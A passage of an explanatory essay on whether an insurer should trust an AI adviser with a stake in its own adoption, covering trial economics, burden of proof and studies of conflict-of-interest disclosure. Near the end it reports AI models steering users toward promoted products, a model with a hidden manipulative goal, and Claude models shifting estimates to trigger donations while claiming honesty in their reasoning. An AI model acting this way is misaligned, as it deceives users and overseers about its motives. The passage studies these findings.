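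A reversible trial can help in two ways. First, if the insurer keeps its staff while it tests AI, a wrong adoption no longer costs £20,000 in rehiring and retraining. The threshold for starting with AI falls to 10,000/25,000, or 40%, so starting with it makes sense even at a probability of 60%. Second, the trial provides information. At a probability of 71%, adopting AI permanently has an expected cost of £8,600, which a trial that always identified the better option would save. A trial that was wrong 10% of the time, whichever option was better, would leave an expected cost of about £1,900, so it would be worth about £6,700.

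The insurer should run the trial if it costs less than that, including the wages of the staff it keeps and the errors that either option makes during the trial. A trial is worth less where the adviser recommends staff, because AI has only a 15% chance of being better there and even a perfect trial would save £2,250 per type. The insurer should spend most of its trial budget on recommendations of AI, but test a few of the others to check the 15% estimate.

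Before the trial starts, the insurer should decide how it will measure success, how many claims it will audit, and what result would make it return the work to staff.

After adopting AI, the insurer should keep enough trained staff to handle a random share of claims, so that it doesn't lose its comparison group as METR's later study partly did. If it audits 1,000 AI-handled claims and 1,000 staff-handled claims a year, and error rates are about 6%, the margin of error on the difference is about two percentage points. An audit of that size could detect AI becoming much worse than staff, but not a change of half a point.

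### Who should carry the burden of proof

Some people argue that an adviser with a stake should have to prove its case. Others reply that rejecting sound advice because of its source also does harm. Doctors have had this dispute about drug companies. *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) describes an experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues in which 269 physicians read summaries of invented drug trials. The researchers varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or nobody as the funder.

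The physicians recognised the weaker trials, but they also trusted company-funded trials less than other trials with equally good methods. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that they were 32% less likely to prescribe a drug if a company had funded the trial than if the summary named no funder. The difference was similar for high-rigour and low-rigour trials. Kesselheim and colleagues argued that a trial's methods should matter more than its funding. "Believe the data", an editorial in the same journal, also criticised the physicians' lower trust in company-funded trials.

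NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) took the opposite side. Suspicion is reasonable because company-funded trials report positive conclusions more often, and company documents released in lawsuits have revealed selective reporting. A summary may also leave out the choices that favoured the drug, so readers can't always judge a trial's methods from it.

It isn't clear how much doctors discount real research. The French experiment used 75 real trials and found no large effect, and *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* found no association between funding disclosure and Dutch psychiatrists' judgements of an invented trial. These results weaken the claim that disclosure makes doctors reject good evidence, but they don't settle whether doctors should be more suspicious.

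For the insurer, the dispute is partly about costs. A burden of proof is a high threshold *C*/(*B* + *C*). Demanding 95% certainty before adopting AI makes sense if a wrong adoption costs 19 times as much as a wrong refusal, but is far too strict if the two cost the same. If the insurer rejected all 160 of the adviser's recommendations to use AI, it would use staff for everything and be wrong about 120 types, compared with 52 if it followed them. Rejecting them all is cheaper only if a wrong adoption costs more than about 2.5 times (114/46) as much as a wrong refusal.

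The strict default is therefore reasonable for choices that are hard to reverse, such as closing a claims department, but too cautious for a cheap trial. In either case, asking the AI supplier for evidence makes sense, since the supplier often has records from other customers. The adviser's stake should matter most when the insurer has only the adviser's opinion. Once independent auditors have counted the errors, the insurer should rely on the count, whoever recommended the system.

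### Why disclosing a conflict may not help

Organisations often disclose conflicts of interest so that people can discount the advice they receive. Experiments with human advisers suggest that this can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from better-informed advisers. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't discount their advice enough to compensate.

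Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving advice. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes another experiment, in which people chose between two prize draws, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers gained only if the person chose the worse draw. When these advisers recommended the worse draw, 52% of people complied if the conflict of interest was secret and 81% if the adviser had disclosed it. People trusted the advice less after disclosure, but they felt uncomfortable implying that the adviser was corrupt.

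Studies outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. University of Utah Health (2016) reports on 219 men with prostate cancer. Of the 35 whose surgeons admitted a bias toward surgery, 25 had surgery (71%), compared with 47 of the other 184 (26%). But Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016) found in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* that surgeons also recommended surgery more strongly when they disclosed their bias. The patients may have responded to the stronger recommendation rather than the disclosure.

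Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers risk their reputation or face penalties. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. In practice, biased advisers often believe what they say. Cain isn't a neutral judge, since he helped run the studies that found disclosure harmful, but his objection fits AI advice well because an adviser who is sincerely mistaken about AI isn't lying.

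The human findings probably transfer to AI only in part:

- People tend to stay too close to a figure they have heard, even when they know it is unreliable. This happens in the listener, so it probably applies to AI advice too.
- The fear of insulting an adviser should be weaker with software. It might remain if a colleague or salesperson presents the AI's recommendation.
- Human advisers may exaggerate after disclosure because they feel they have given fair warning. Whether language models do anything similar needs its own test, with the same conflict disclosed in some conversations and not in others.

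Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested disclosure directly with AI in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. People chose an e-book with help from a model that promoted a randomly selected fifth of the catalogue. They chose a promoted book 61.2% of the time, compared with 22.4% for people using an ordinary search engine. Adding "Sponsored" labels and a warning reduced the AI figure only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

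Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had more success with detailed warnings in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Their 488 participants asked for advice from a model with a harmful hidden goal. For some of them, a separate interface identified the model's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less toward the model's goal than the other participants' did. But every participant spoke to a manipulative model, so the experiment can't show whether such warnings would also make people reject good advice. The study also measured beliefs rather than purchases, which makes it hard to compare with the e-book experiment.

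Someone other than the AI adviser should disclose the adviser's bias. In the AI bubble test, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected their answer. Betley and colleagues found a clearer failure. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an answer on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. Claude models often revised their estimates until they reached the side that triggered the donation, while repeatedly stating in their reasoning that they were being honest and accurate.

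The insurer's auditors could instead tell managers that the adviser was right 71% of the time when it recommended AI and 85% of the time when it recommended staff. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that people may ignore a disclosed conflict of interest because they don't know how it affects the advice, which managers could judge from these figures. The researchers' experiments also suggest letting managers decide in private, after a delay, and giving them a second opinion from someone without a stake. The second opinion helped only when people received both pieces of advice together, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased.
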